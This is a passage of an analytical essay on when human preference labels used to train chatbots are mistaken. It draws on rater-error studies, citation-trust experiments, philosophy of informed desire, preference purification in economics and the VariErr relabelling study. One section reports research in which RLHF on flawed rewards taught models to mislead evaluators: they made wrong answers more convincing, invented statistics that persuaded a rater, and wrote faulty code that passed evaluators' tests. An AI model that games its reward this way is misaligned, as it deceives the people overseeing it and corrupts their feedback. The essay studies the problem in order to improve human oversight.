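| Rater | Believes B's claim? | Choice once they know the facts | Misinformed preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an accurate answer | Yes | A | Yes |
| Mostly wants a warm answer | Yes | B | No |
| The baker | No | B | No |

To show that a preference was misinformed, we have to show that the rater missed an error in the chosen response and would not have preferred that response if they had noticed it.

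"Changed nothing else" can't be taken quite literally, because someone who learns that B is wrong about staling will probably also stop trusting its recommendation to use the fridge. It seems reasonable to let the rater draw such conclusions, as long as their values stay the same.

The test also needs adjusting when a rater has several false beliefs. Suppose the rater believes B's false claim about staling and has also misread A as telling people to throw bread away after a day. If we correct only the belief about staling, they still reject A because its advice seems absurd. If we correct only the misreading, they still choose B because they believe its claim. They switch to A only when we correct both, so it is better to correct all the rater's false beliefs about the responses together rather than one at a time.

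One could ask raters what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, describes this as a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because the rater's prior beliefs can still distort the answer. A rater who is certain that cold keeps food fresh may find it hard to imagine the opposite. Showing raters the evidence and asking again would be more reliable, but this requires someone who already knows the facts.

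### Do raters notice factual errors?

Confident wording can hide errors. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the responses. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and this gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary responses, but the researchers found that they contained fewer.

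The researchers knew what they were testing for and acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. A bigger limitation for the present question is that one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another scored overall quality. More assertive responses got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but this could be because raters believed them, because they liked the tone, or because good responses tend to sound assertive. The experiment shows that tone can produce false beliefs about a response, but not that those beliefs changed which response anyone preferred.

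A year later, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on imperfect feedback. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The table shows how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
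|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Approval from a model of human judgments on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Approval from a model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but it made their mistakes more convincing. One trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. Faulty programs often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

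On the question task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had a reason to be accurate, and approving a wrong answer was a mistake by their own standard. However, they judged one output at a time rather than choosing between two. The models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The same mechanism could still affect preference labels. If raters prefer convincing errors to accurate answers, training on their labels may produce more convincing errors, which would cause more misinformed preferences in the next round.

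*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an experiment in which three people compared pairs of long factual answers. One answer in each pair contained one to three planted errors, such as a wrong name or date. On average, people called 18% of the pairs ties. When they did choose, they picked the answer with planted errors 23% of the time. Both answers came from the same model, on a setting that makes its outputs similar, so style gave people less reason than usual to choose the less accurate one. Some may still have noticed an error and preferred the answer containing it for its wording or length.

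Adding more raters corrects only some of these mistakes. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people, who could research the claims online, judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 judgments per sentence. If five people were each right 75.1% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some sentences mislead many people. If a claim about bread is one of these, a majority of raters may share a false belief, and their agreement will make the misinformed label look more trustworthy.

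### Do citations mislead voters?

Citations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Visitors to a website asked their own questions, read responses from two anonymous models and voted for the one they preferred. In seven weeks, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

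One study treats the response that won a vote as the one that better suited that user, not as objectively "correct", since only the user knows what they meant by the question. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons to check that people weren't voting at random. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The disagreements could come from differences in taste or from factual mistakes on either side.

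The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. A language model split each response into claims and classified each citation as supporting, irrelevant to or contradicting its claim. This was expensive, so they did it for only about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. They added the count of each type of citation to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes.

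The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes. In a Bradley-Terry model, a response whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit lead in supporting citations wins 57% of the time, and the same is true for irrelevant citations. The units are normalised and may stand for different numbers of citations, so an irrelevant citation isn't necessarily worth exactly as much as a supporting one.

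Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be influenced by the mere presence of citations. This could produce misinformed preferences if a voter sees a link after a claim, assumes that the page supports it, and prefers the response for that reason. But the researchers describe their analysis as "purely correlational", and there are other possible explanations. Responses with many irrelevant citations may also be more thorough. Some voters may like having links to explore, whether or not the links support the claims. And a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant, so a voter who believed it may have been right.

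Even if we proved that extra irrelevant citations win votes, we could not tell which votes were mistaken. Suppose the citations raised a response's share from 50 votes in 100 to 57, entirely by misleading people and without putting anyone off. Fifty of the 57 voters would have chosen the response anyway, so only seven preferences would be misinformed, and we could not tell from the data which seven.

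*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised experiment to test whether citations cause people to trust an answer. About 300 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants the cited pages were relevant, and for others the researchers picked them at random from pages found for other people's questions. Even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did.

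A random citation doesn't support an answer, so the extra trust was unjustified, even if the answer happened to be true. Participants checked where the citations led in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them. When they checked and the citations were random, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Perhaps they noticed that the sources were irrelevant, or perhaps people who check sources are more sceptical to begin with. Ding and colleagues measured trust in one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how often unjustified trust changes which of two answers someone prefers.

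### Asking again after a fact-check

The most direct way to find misinformed preferences would be to let raters choose, correct their false beliefs about the responses, and have them choose again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed through repeated comparisons that people often change their answers without any correction, so the experiment would need a control group. Researchers could give a fact-check to a random half of the raters and ask the other half to choose again without one. The difference between the two groups' switching rates would show the effect of the correction.

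In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with ratings instead of choices. They had 200 people shop in a simulated online store with help from a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot had data on whether each product met the requirement, but the participant had to ask. After deciding whether to buy something, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

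Half the participants used a chatbot trained on feedback given right after a conversation. The other half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, such as learning that the product was unsuitable. (A language model stood in for people when the researchers collected this feedback.)

| Chatbot's training feedback | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
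| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Participants first rated the two chatbots as equally good. Ratings of the first chatbot later dropped even though the conversations hadn't changed, so the drop must come from what participants learned between the two ratings or from being asked twice. Being asked twice probably doesn't explain the drop, because ratings of the second chatbot barely moved. Many participants had apparently rated the first chatbot highly because they believed it had helped them find a suitable product.

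Participants never compared two responses, so a lower rating doesn't show that a preference reversed. Someone who gave a chatbot 4 and then 2 might still have preferred it to a worse one. Some may also have been rating their disappointing purchase rather than the advice. Liang and colleagues show that sincere feedback can depend heavily on false beliefs, but they don't show how many preference labels would change after a fact-check.

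The form of the fact-check also matters. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters relied too much on an AI assistant when it displayed its reasoning, verdict and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and quotations, although even this stopped helping as they gained practice. This suggests giving raters in the bread example a page about staling instead of telling them that B is false. Raters might also infer from a bare verdict which answer the researchers want, and a rater who switches to please them hasn't shown that the earlier preference was misinformed.

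### Mistaken beliefs about the model being trained

Raters can understand both options perfectly and still be wrong about what a model will do after learning from their label. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one far away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly has reason to prefer the short road. If the car drives imperfectly, learning from that preference could lead it to take the short road and fall off the cliff.

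To find out whether such beliefs affect preferences, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it crashing into obstacles, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

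The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from participants who saw no video. The comparison included only 46 people per group and counted only the answers they were extremely confident about. Still, the groups compared clips from the same set, so the difference probably came from what they expected of the car.

Dandekar and colleagues also worked out how much harm a wrong expectation can do. Let δ (delta) be the gap between how valuable the rater thinks one action is and how valuable they would ideally think it. Let γ (gamma) be the discount factor, a number below 1 that says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In a simple setting with error-free labels that the trained agent follows exactly, the agent's expected total reward falls by at most:

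δ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times the size of the rater's error, because one bad choice can affect everything that follows.

The researchers define the ideal expectation as whichever one leads to labels that produce the best agent. This isn't always the accurate expectation, so correcting a rater's belief can make the labels less useful. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid with a cliff at one edge, and sometimes moved at random. When half its moves were random, it did best with labels from a simulated rater who knew this. But when only a tenth were random, it did better with labels from a rater who wrongly assumed that it never moved at random (an average reward of 3.11, against 1.47 with the correct assumption).

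Something similar could happen with chatbots. Suppose a rater prefers a response that works out a hard sum to one that says "I'm not sure", because they think the model can do such sums reliably. If the model can't, the label may teach it to give confident wrong answers. The rater has no false belief about either response, so the preference isn't misinformed in the sense used so far. The label is correct if the project asked which response the rater would rather receive, but if it asked which behaviour the model should learn, the rater's answer depended on a false belief about the model. The same counterfactual test would show this.

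### What if the rater doesn't care about the truth?

A user can reasonably value style over accuracy, as the baker does, and it would be presumptuous to call that preference mistaken just because a developer cares more about facts.

Votes suggest that people care about accuracy, but not above everything else. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed more than 115,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), using a language model to score each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. They estimate that a typical user picks a response scored 10 over an otherwise similar one scored 7 only 57% of the time. The figure rises to 73% when the scores are 7 and 3. A response that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. They also estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

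The 16% of users who appear indifferent to accuracy may include some who want an accurate answer but can't tell which one is accurate. These users may have misinformed preferences, but their votes look the same as those of users who don't care about accuracy, whose preferences no fact-check would change. The estimate also depends on the assumption that no users prefer inaccurate answers. When Fradkin and colleagues dropped this assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly preferred inaccurate answers fitted the data equally well. Errors in the accuracy scores may also explain some of the apparent indifference.

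In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave, taken from the PRISM dataset, and found that truthfulness was the most common value. It appeared in 49% of the descriptions, and the next most common value appeared in 23%. The other 51% may care about truthfulness too, since the descriptions averaged only about 40 words. But people had different ideas of what truthfulness involves. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Raters may therefore not all accept the same fact-check, although this is less of a problem for questions about bread than for questions about politics.

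If a rater doesn't care about the facts, whether those facts can make the rater's label mistaken depends on what the label means. If it means only that the rater would rather receive B, the facts can't make it mistaken.

If the label claims that B is the better answer to the user's question, it can still be mistaken when the rater doesn't care whether B is accurate. A proofreader who doesn't care about spelling still makes a mistake by approving a misspelt word, because spelling is part of the job. Here the user asked whether bread keeps longer in the fridge, so getting that right is part of answering well. The same holds if the guidelines put truth first. But if the user had asked for a tall tale about a loaf that never goes stale, a false claim about bread would not count against a response. The label could still rest on another factual mistake, for example if the user wanted at most 100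 words and the rater wrongly believed that the chosen story was short enough.

The baker's label can also mislead a developer without being mistaken. The baker knows that B is wrong and can enjoy its warm tone without following its advice. Someone who needs to know where to keep their bread may believe B and end up with a stale loaf. The label is good evidence of what people like when they can see the error, but poor evidence of what would satisfy someone who can't.

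*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* objects that even asking people what they would prefer if they were wrong makes accuracy depend on preference, when it should depend on reality. The claim that the fridge slows staling is indeed false whatever anyone prefers, but it doesn't follow that the baker misreported a preference. A project that needs both kinds of information can ask raters which response is accurate and, separately, which one they would rather receive. The baker could then correctly answer A to the first question and B to the second.

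## Is a label wrong if the rater would take it back on reflection?

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for a message declining a friend's wedding invitation and mentions that the friend's father died last month. Response A is plain and kind, and response B is very funny. The rater reads the full request and both responses, laughs at B and picks it. On the way home, it occurs to them that someone in mourning may not want a joke, and they wish they had picked A.

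The label is mistaken by the standard of reflective judgment, by which the right label is the one the rater would choose if they were informed and thinking clearly. The rater knew about the death when they chose B, but didn't think about what it meant for the message. They did prefer B when they clicked it, so this wasn't a slip, and they didn't believe anything false. If the guidelines don't cover tone, the label doesn't break them either.

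The rater picked B because it made them laugh and never asked themselves whether it would suit the friend, so they didn't falsely believe that it would. Some raters in this position would have believed that. Neither response contains a factual error.

### What reflection adds to a fact-check

A crowdworker overlooked something similar in *Label from Somewhere*, a study by Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026). Thirty people rated the fairness of two texts, then went back over them, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained how their own background affected that view. The crowdworker first rated a job advert "very fair". When she returned to it, she pointed out that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly.

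This shows that a rater can notice a reason on a second look that she missed on the first, but the task also pushed her towards reasons of this kind, because Arzberger and colleagues had deliberately filled the texts with cues about fairness and asked participants to think about their social identity. She also judged one text rather than choosing between two. And she gave her rating before she looked again, so we don't know how much she would have changed it.

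People comparing chatbot responses can easily miss things too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* blurred the text of 1,000 response pairs, so raters had to uncover it with the mouse. They skipped the later parts of responses more than the earlier parts, and they went back to the prompt in only 26% of trials. When they reread, the last response they returned to was usually the one they chose, perhaps as a final check. A rater who never reaches the last paragraph is missing information, and showing it to them may be enough to correct the label. The rater in the wedding example already had all the information but needed to think about it.

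Reflection should also remove the influence of wording and order. If a rater who picks whichever response they read first were thinking clearly, they would notice this and judge the responses some other way.

A rater can also change their criteria. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, judged replies to people struggling with self-discipline. They judged which advice was best overall and which would bring the most long-term benefit. In the second of two studies, human comments polished by a language model came first overall, but polished comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o came first for long-term benefit.

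No new fact about the replies explains this difference. The rankings combine many people's judgments, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind, and neither ranking corrects the other. But a rater who picks the most appealing reply, and only later asks which one would help in a year's time, could also switch without learning anything new about the replies.

### What would a fully informed rater choose?

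Philosophers developed this kind of standard to explain what is good for a person. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose a rater likes long answers only because their teachers praised long essays. The preference might fade if they pictured clearly how often the extra paragraphs gave them no useful information. If it did, Brandt's test would count the preference as irrational.

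In 1986, Peter Railton gave the idea a different form, in which the informed self acts as an adviser. His version depends on what the adviser would want for the ordinary self, not for himself. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and clear liquids would do him more good. A fully informed Lonnie would see this and want the actual Lonnie to drink them.

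The difference matters for raters because someone who knew everything about staling would need neither of the two answers about bread, and might pick the false one because it amused them. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) describes a similar problem. If she knew all publicly available information, she might have no desire left to read and learn, but we can't infer from this whether learning is in her interest now. Railton's version avoids the problem because it depends on which answer the informed rater would want their uninformed self to receive. If that self has a loaf to store, the informed rater would presumably choose the true answer.

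Other cases are harder, such as when a devout rater picks the response that affirms the faith of the user who is struggling with a loss. To inform this rater fully, we might have to give them a vivid sense of what it is like to grieve with faith and without it. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can simply add up such experiences, because having one changes how the next one feels. The rater's final view might therefore depend on which kind of grief they learned about first.

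Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information could also change someone's character. The changed person might not share the concerns that made the choice matter to the rater. It would then be unclear why the rater should accept that person's verdict any more than a stranger's.

These objections are strong against a standard of full information, but weaker against a standard of a few minutes' thought. A rater who realises on the way home that a joke might hurt a grieving friend is plainly the same person who gave the label. But the result of even modest reflection can depend on the order in which the rater considers cases. A rater who starts by imagining people acting on false advice may decide that accuracy should outweigh everything else. If they had started by imagining people ignoring correct advice because it sounded rude, they might have settled on a rule that gives tone more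 weight, and then judged accuracy by that rule.

Thoma considers a more limited idealisation, in which good reasoning starts from the person's current interests and leaves the fundamental ones unchanged. The person can then be mistaken, by their own standards, about how to serve those interests. On this version, the wedding rater made a mistake if they already cared about the friend's feelings. The baker who knowingly prefers a warm but false answer about bread made no mistake, unless warmth was a poor way of getting something else they wanted. The limitation makes the standard easier to defend, but it also means that no one can discover through reflection that their basic values are wrong.

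### Is there a rational rater inside the rater?

Economists have argued about a similar standard. People's choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant to their interests, such as how prominently a cafeteria displays its cakes. Many behavioural economists treat some of these choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning, an approach called preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, use a standard close to the definition of reflective judgment. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

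Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's job is to recover them. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

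One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and said at what prices they would sell it. Others chose between receiving a mug and receiving various amounts of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups would leave with either a mug or money. Being given a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

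They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, and a memory that holds all published information. In every other way he is like an ordinary man called Joe, who is more likely to choose cream cake when it is prominently displayed. The cake's position could also affect SuperReasoner's choice, because he can reason perfectly and still find a cake in front of him more tempting than one at the back.

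Suppose a rater is choosing between a warm answer and a short one, both accurate, and picks whichever they read first. With perfect logic, the rater would notice the inconsistency, but couldn't use logic alone to decide how many extra words the warmth is worth. To call one of the labels a mistake, we need to know which answer the rater would choose without biases, and it could be either.

Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clear. Energy companies may sell exactly the same product at different prices, and customers who want to pay less often fail to find the cheapest deal. We can identify this mistake because we can rank the options by price, whatever the customer thinks. A rater who wants the accurate answer about bread but picks the false one makes the same kind of mistake. There is no such independent ranking for an apple and a Mars bar, or for a warm answer and a short one.

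Hausman, who treats preferences as overall evaluations, replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent. He described someone who generally cares about their health and appearance and deeply regrets their occasional sugar binges. We can infer from these ordinary facts that health matters more to this person than the pleasure of sweets, and therefore that they would do better to choose fruit. Similarly, if the wedding rater is usually considerate and regrets picking the joke, we can infer that A fits their concerns better.

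In their response, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden add detail to Hausman's example. In their version, Joe cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks people can stick to their resolutions too rigidly. In front of a mirror, he regrets having eaten cake. But if he had been in the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. His regret therefore doesn't show which choice was the mistake. If we asked him which situation brings out his true self, his answer might depend on where he was when we asked.

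A rater's regrets can conflict in the same way. After reading a complaint from someone who wanted a quick answer, a rater may regret picking the warm response. After labelling a dozen curt responses, the same rater may regret picking the short one. If a developer asks the rater to reconsider only after the complaint, only the labels favouring warm responses will look like mistakes.

Infante and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to think purified preferences exist, at least if they have to stay the same across contexts. This is a stronger claim than that they are hard to discover.

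We can also purify preferences without assuming an inner agent if we define rationality by how someone's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. The philosopher John Broome has developed this conception in detail. A person's purified preferences are then the ones they would have if their beliefs, intentions and preferences were made consistent with as little change as possible. For example, someone is inconsistent if they intend to stay healthy, believe that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and intend to choose cake. Changing the last intention removes the inconsistency.

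A rater might think truth matters most in practical answers, know that B is false, and still prefer B because it is friendly. We could make this rater consistent either by switching their preference to A or by keeping B and giving up the principle. If both changes are equally small, the definition doesn't determine whether the label was mistaken. We might settle the question by appealing to widely shared views about what is good for people, but then the verdict would no longer come only from the rater's own attitudes.

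Consistency doesn't resolve Joe's case either. He may have one consistent set of attitudes in the cafeteria and another in front of the mirror.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel take a more cautious approach, which Thoma defends. They discard only choices that are clearly mistakes. They then count one option as better for a person only if, in the remaining choices, the person never picks the other when both are available. If the choices conflict, they leave open which option is better.

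A developer could apply this standard by showing a rater the same pair several times, in both orders, and discarding any choice that came from a misreading. If the rater then always picked A, an earlier label for B would be mistaken. If their choice depended on the order, the standard wouldn't settle whether the label was mistaken. Leaving the question open seems better than treating one order as unbiased, since the rater always has to read one response first.

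### What happens when people do reconsider?

We can't observe what a rater would choose with perfect information and unlimited time, only what raters choose when asked again. There are very few studies in which raters revise their own comparisons of chatbot responses after a discussion or a critique. OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often about summaries they had discussed, but people can also agree out of deference. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the shoppers who lowered their ratings had learned whether their purchases were suitable, so new facts explain much of that change.

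The best evidence on repeated choices without new facts comes from moral questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, changing only the order of presentation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger study of the same kind and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session included 60 comparisons of invented patients, who differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six comparisons came up twice in every session.

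On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time. They were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, so spending more time on a question didn't necessarily lead to a firmer view. Nobody asked the participants to question their earlier choices when they answered again.

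Some participants relied more and more on the features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case their early answers better reflect what they think. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers do. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers conclude that we need to know people's reasons for them.

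A critique or other outside help could prompt more thought, but it can also mislead people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people answer questions that had reference answers, on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Some worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from a language model, each with a short reason. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters.

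On questions the model had got wrong on its own, raters working alone were right 36.7% of the time, and raters who saw its suggestions were right only 20.6% of the time. On questions the model had got right, raters with suggestions did 7.3 percentage points better. The study compares answers given with and without help, so it doesn't show individual raters changing their minds, and Shi and colleagues caution that the help may not have caused the differences. Still, if a rater switches from B to A after reading an AI's critique, we can't assume that the switch was an improvement. Shi and colleagues could count the errors because they had an answer key, which wouldn't exist for a choice between two accurate responses.

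*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) is more encouraging about revision. People did three tasks, including rating and answering questions, and then revised their answers in a second pass. Agreement rose on all three. When a question has a right answer, we can check whether people moved towards it, but closer agreement on ratings doesn't by itself show that anyone corrected a mistake.

### A correction or a new preference?

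A rater who changes their mind can reject "B is better" and still have been right that they preferred B, as in Kölbel's example of the two painters. To judge the label on reflection, we must also decide whether the rater had reason to choose A even when they first chose B.

The rater's explanation can help to answer this. The table shows four raters who first picked B and now pick A.

| Why the rater now picks A | Was the label for B mistaken on reflection? |
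|---|---|
| They realise that a joke could hurt the grieving friend, whose feelings they cared about all along | Yes |
| After a month of labelling, they have grown tired of chatty answers | Probably not |
| They read a critique of B and gave in without being convinced | The switch doesn't show this |
| They happened to read A first this time | The switch doesn't show this |

The first rater can point to a reason that already mattered to them when they picked B, so A was the better choice by their own standards at the time. The second rater has acquired a new preference. They might say they were wrong ever to like chatty answers, but if they enjoyed those answers and overlooked nothing about them, they seem to be describing their present taste more than discovering an error.

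The crowdworker who reconsidered the job advert could belong in either of the first two rows. If she already thought it unfair to exclude capable people for no good reason, she had failed to apply a standard she already held. If she came to think so only while doing the task, her view of fairness had changed. She had rated the advert as fair, so in either case she may now consider that rating false.

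A developer can have good reason to follow a new preference without treating the old label as a mistake. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow people's earlier preferences, their later ones or some combination, and argue that it should take account of legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection. A model that serves the second rater should probably become less chatty, but it doesn't follow that anyone should reverse the labels this rater gave a month ago.

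To separate these cases, developers need a record of what raters cared about when they first chose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let raters add a note explaining each choice, and comparing two of these notes could show whether a rater had found a new reason or lost interest in an old one. Wu, who found that people often defend choices they never made, suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. That would be more reliable than asking afterwards, because a rater might then make up a reason to fit the new choice. If a rater had written "it should suit the person who receives it" before picking the joke, a later switch to A would look like a correction.

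Developers could also test whether raters reach the same judgment on reflection regardless of which argument they read first. They could give raters who had picked B the best argument for each response, with a random half reading the argument for A first. A third group who had also picked B would choose again without reading either argument, to show how many people switch anyway. If most raters in each of the first two groups switched to A, and few in the third did, that would be good evidence that the original labels were mistaken by this standard. If raters mostly sided with whichever argument they had read last, the experiment would have found no reflective judgment for the labels to match.

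## Do different standards pick out different labels as errors?

To find out, we need several verdicts on each label in the same set. The VariErr dataset, short for "variation versus error", has these, but its labels are for natural language inference, not preferences. They describe how two sentences relate, as in the earlier example about technological advances and electronics. The label is "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" if neither is true.

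The error rates don't apply to preference labels. A rater can defend choosing response B by saying they like it better, which is no defence for labelling a sentence pair "neutral". *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes labelling tasks that make people draw on their own beliefs and experiences. Comparing chatbot responses requires this more often than deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

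A developer could use the same method by asking raters for a reason, asking them later whether it still makes sense, and asking other raters the same question. The method might be even more useful for subjective tasks. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers analyse what nearly 3,000 Reddit comments implied, and found that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible readings of a comment.

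### Judging the reasons a month later

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave the same 500 pairs of sentences to four annotators. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author. In the first round, they could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons.

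The second round began at least a month after the first ended. The same four people saw all the reasons for each item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Every reason therefore received one verdict from its author and three from the others.

A reason passes self-judgment if the annotator who wrote it approves it, and peer judgment if at least two of the other three annotators do. "I don't know" doesn't count as approval. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if no one who gave it approves their own reason. They report errors in 37.6% of items by self-judgment and 51.6% by peer judgment.

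| Who judged | Reasons rejected (of 1,933) | Items reported to contain an error (of 500) | Labels with no accepted reason (of 878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author of the reason | 221 | 188 | 129 |
| The author's peers | 332 | 258 | 236 |

(The last column counts a label once per item, however many annotators gave it.)

The two percentages seem to include every item with at least one rejected reason, which is looser than the definition of an error. If two annotators gave an item the same label and only one of them later rejected their reason, the label isn't an error by that definition. Only 129 labels were errors by self-judgment, too few for each of the 188 items to contain one. So by that definition, at most 25.8% of items contained an error by self-judgment, and at most 47.2% by peer judgment.

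All these figures would probably be lower for an ordinary sample, because the items came from a collection of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

Peers rejected more reasons than authors did, and often different ones. Authors rejected 61 of their own reasons for "neutral" and peers rejected 118, but only 26 reasons were rejected by both. Peers and authors agreed more often about the other labels. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all the labels by how few peer approvals they had, 47 of the top 100 were errors by the author's own judgment, compared with about 15 expected from a random ranking. Peers' verdicts are therefore informative, but they are a poor substitute for asking the author.

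Some researchers use the dataset without applying either test. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that used only the first-round labels, so it included the labels that their own annotators later rejected.

### An item on which the verdicts differ

In one item, annotators read the sentence "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility" and had to decide whether it follows that these students will be delighted to see how sad human misery is. They gave three different labels.

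| Annotator | Label | Reason, in short | Does the author stand by it? | Peers who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral | It isn't clear whether they will be delighted | No | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | Entailment | "Can savor" implies "will be delighted" | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | Neutral | They may be delighted or tortured | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Contradiction | To savor is to understand, not to enjoy | No | 0 of 3 |

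"Entailment" is correct by self-judgment but an error by peer judgment. "Neutral" passes both tests, but a different reason supports it in each. Annotators 1 and 2 rejected both reasons for "neutral" and annotators 3 and 4 accepted both, so the two reasons have different results only because of who wrote them.

Annotator 4 was wrong about the word "savor", which means to enjoy. Annotator 2 understood the word, but the peers who rejected "entailment" had good reason to, because people who can enjoy something won't necessarily be delighted by it.

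On another item, an annotator seems to have been right to reject their own reason for a label, though two of the three peers accepted it. The first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator chose "contradiction" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, then rejected this reason in the second round. The lowest price doesn't determine the highest, so "neutral" is the better label.

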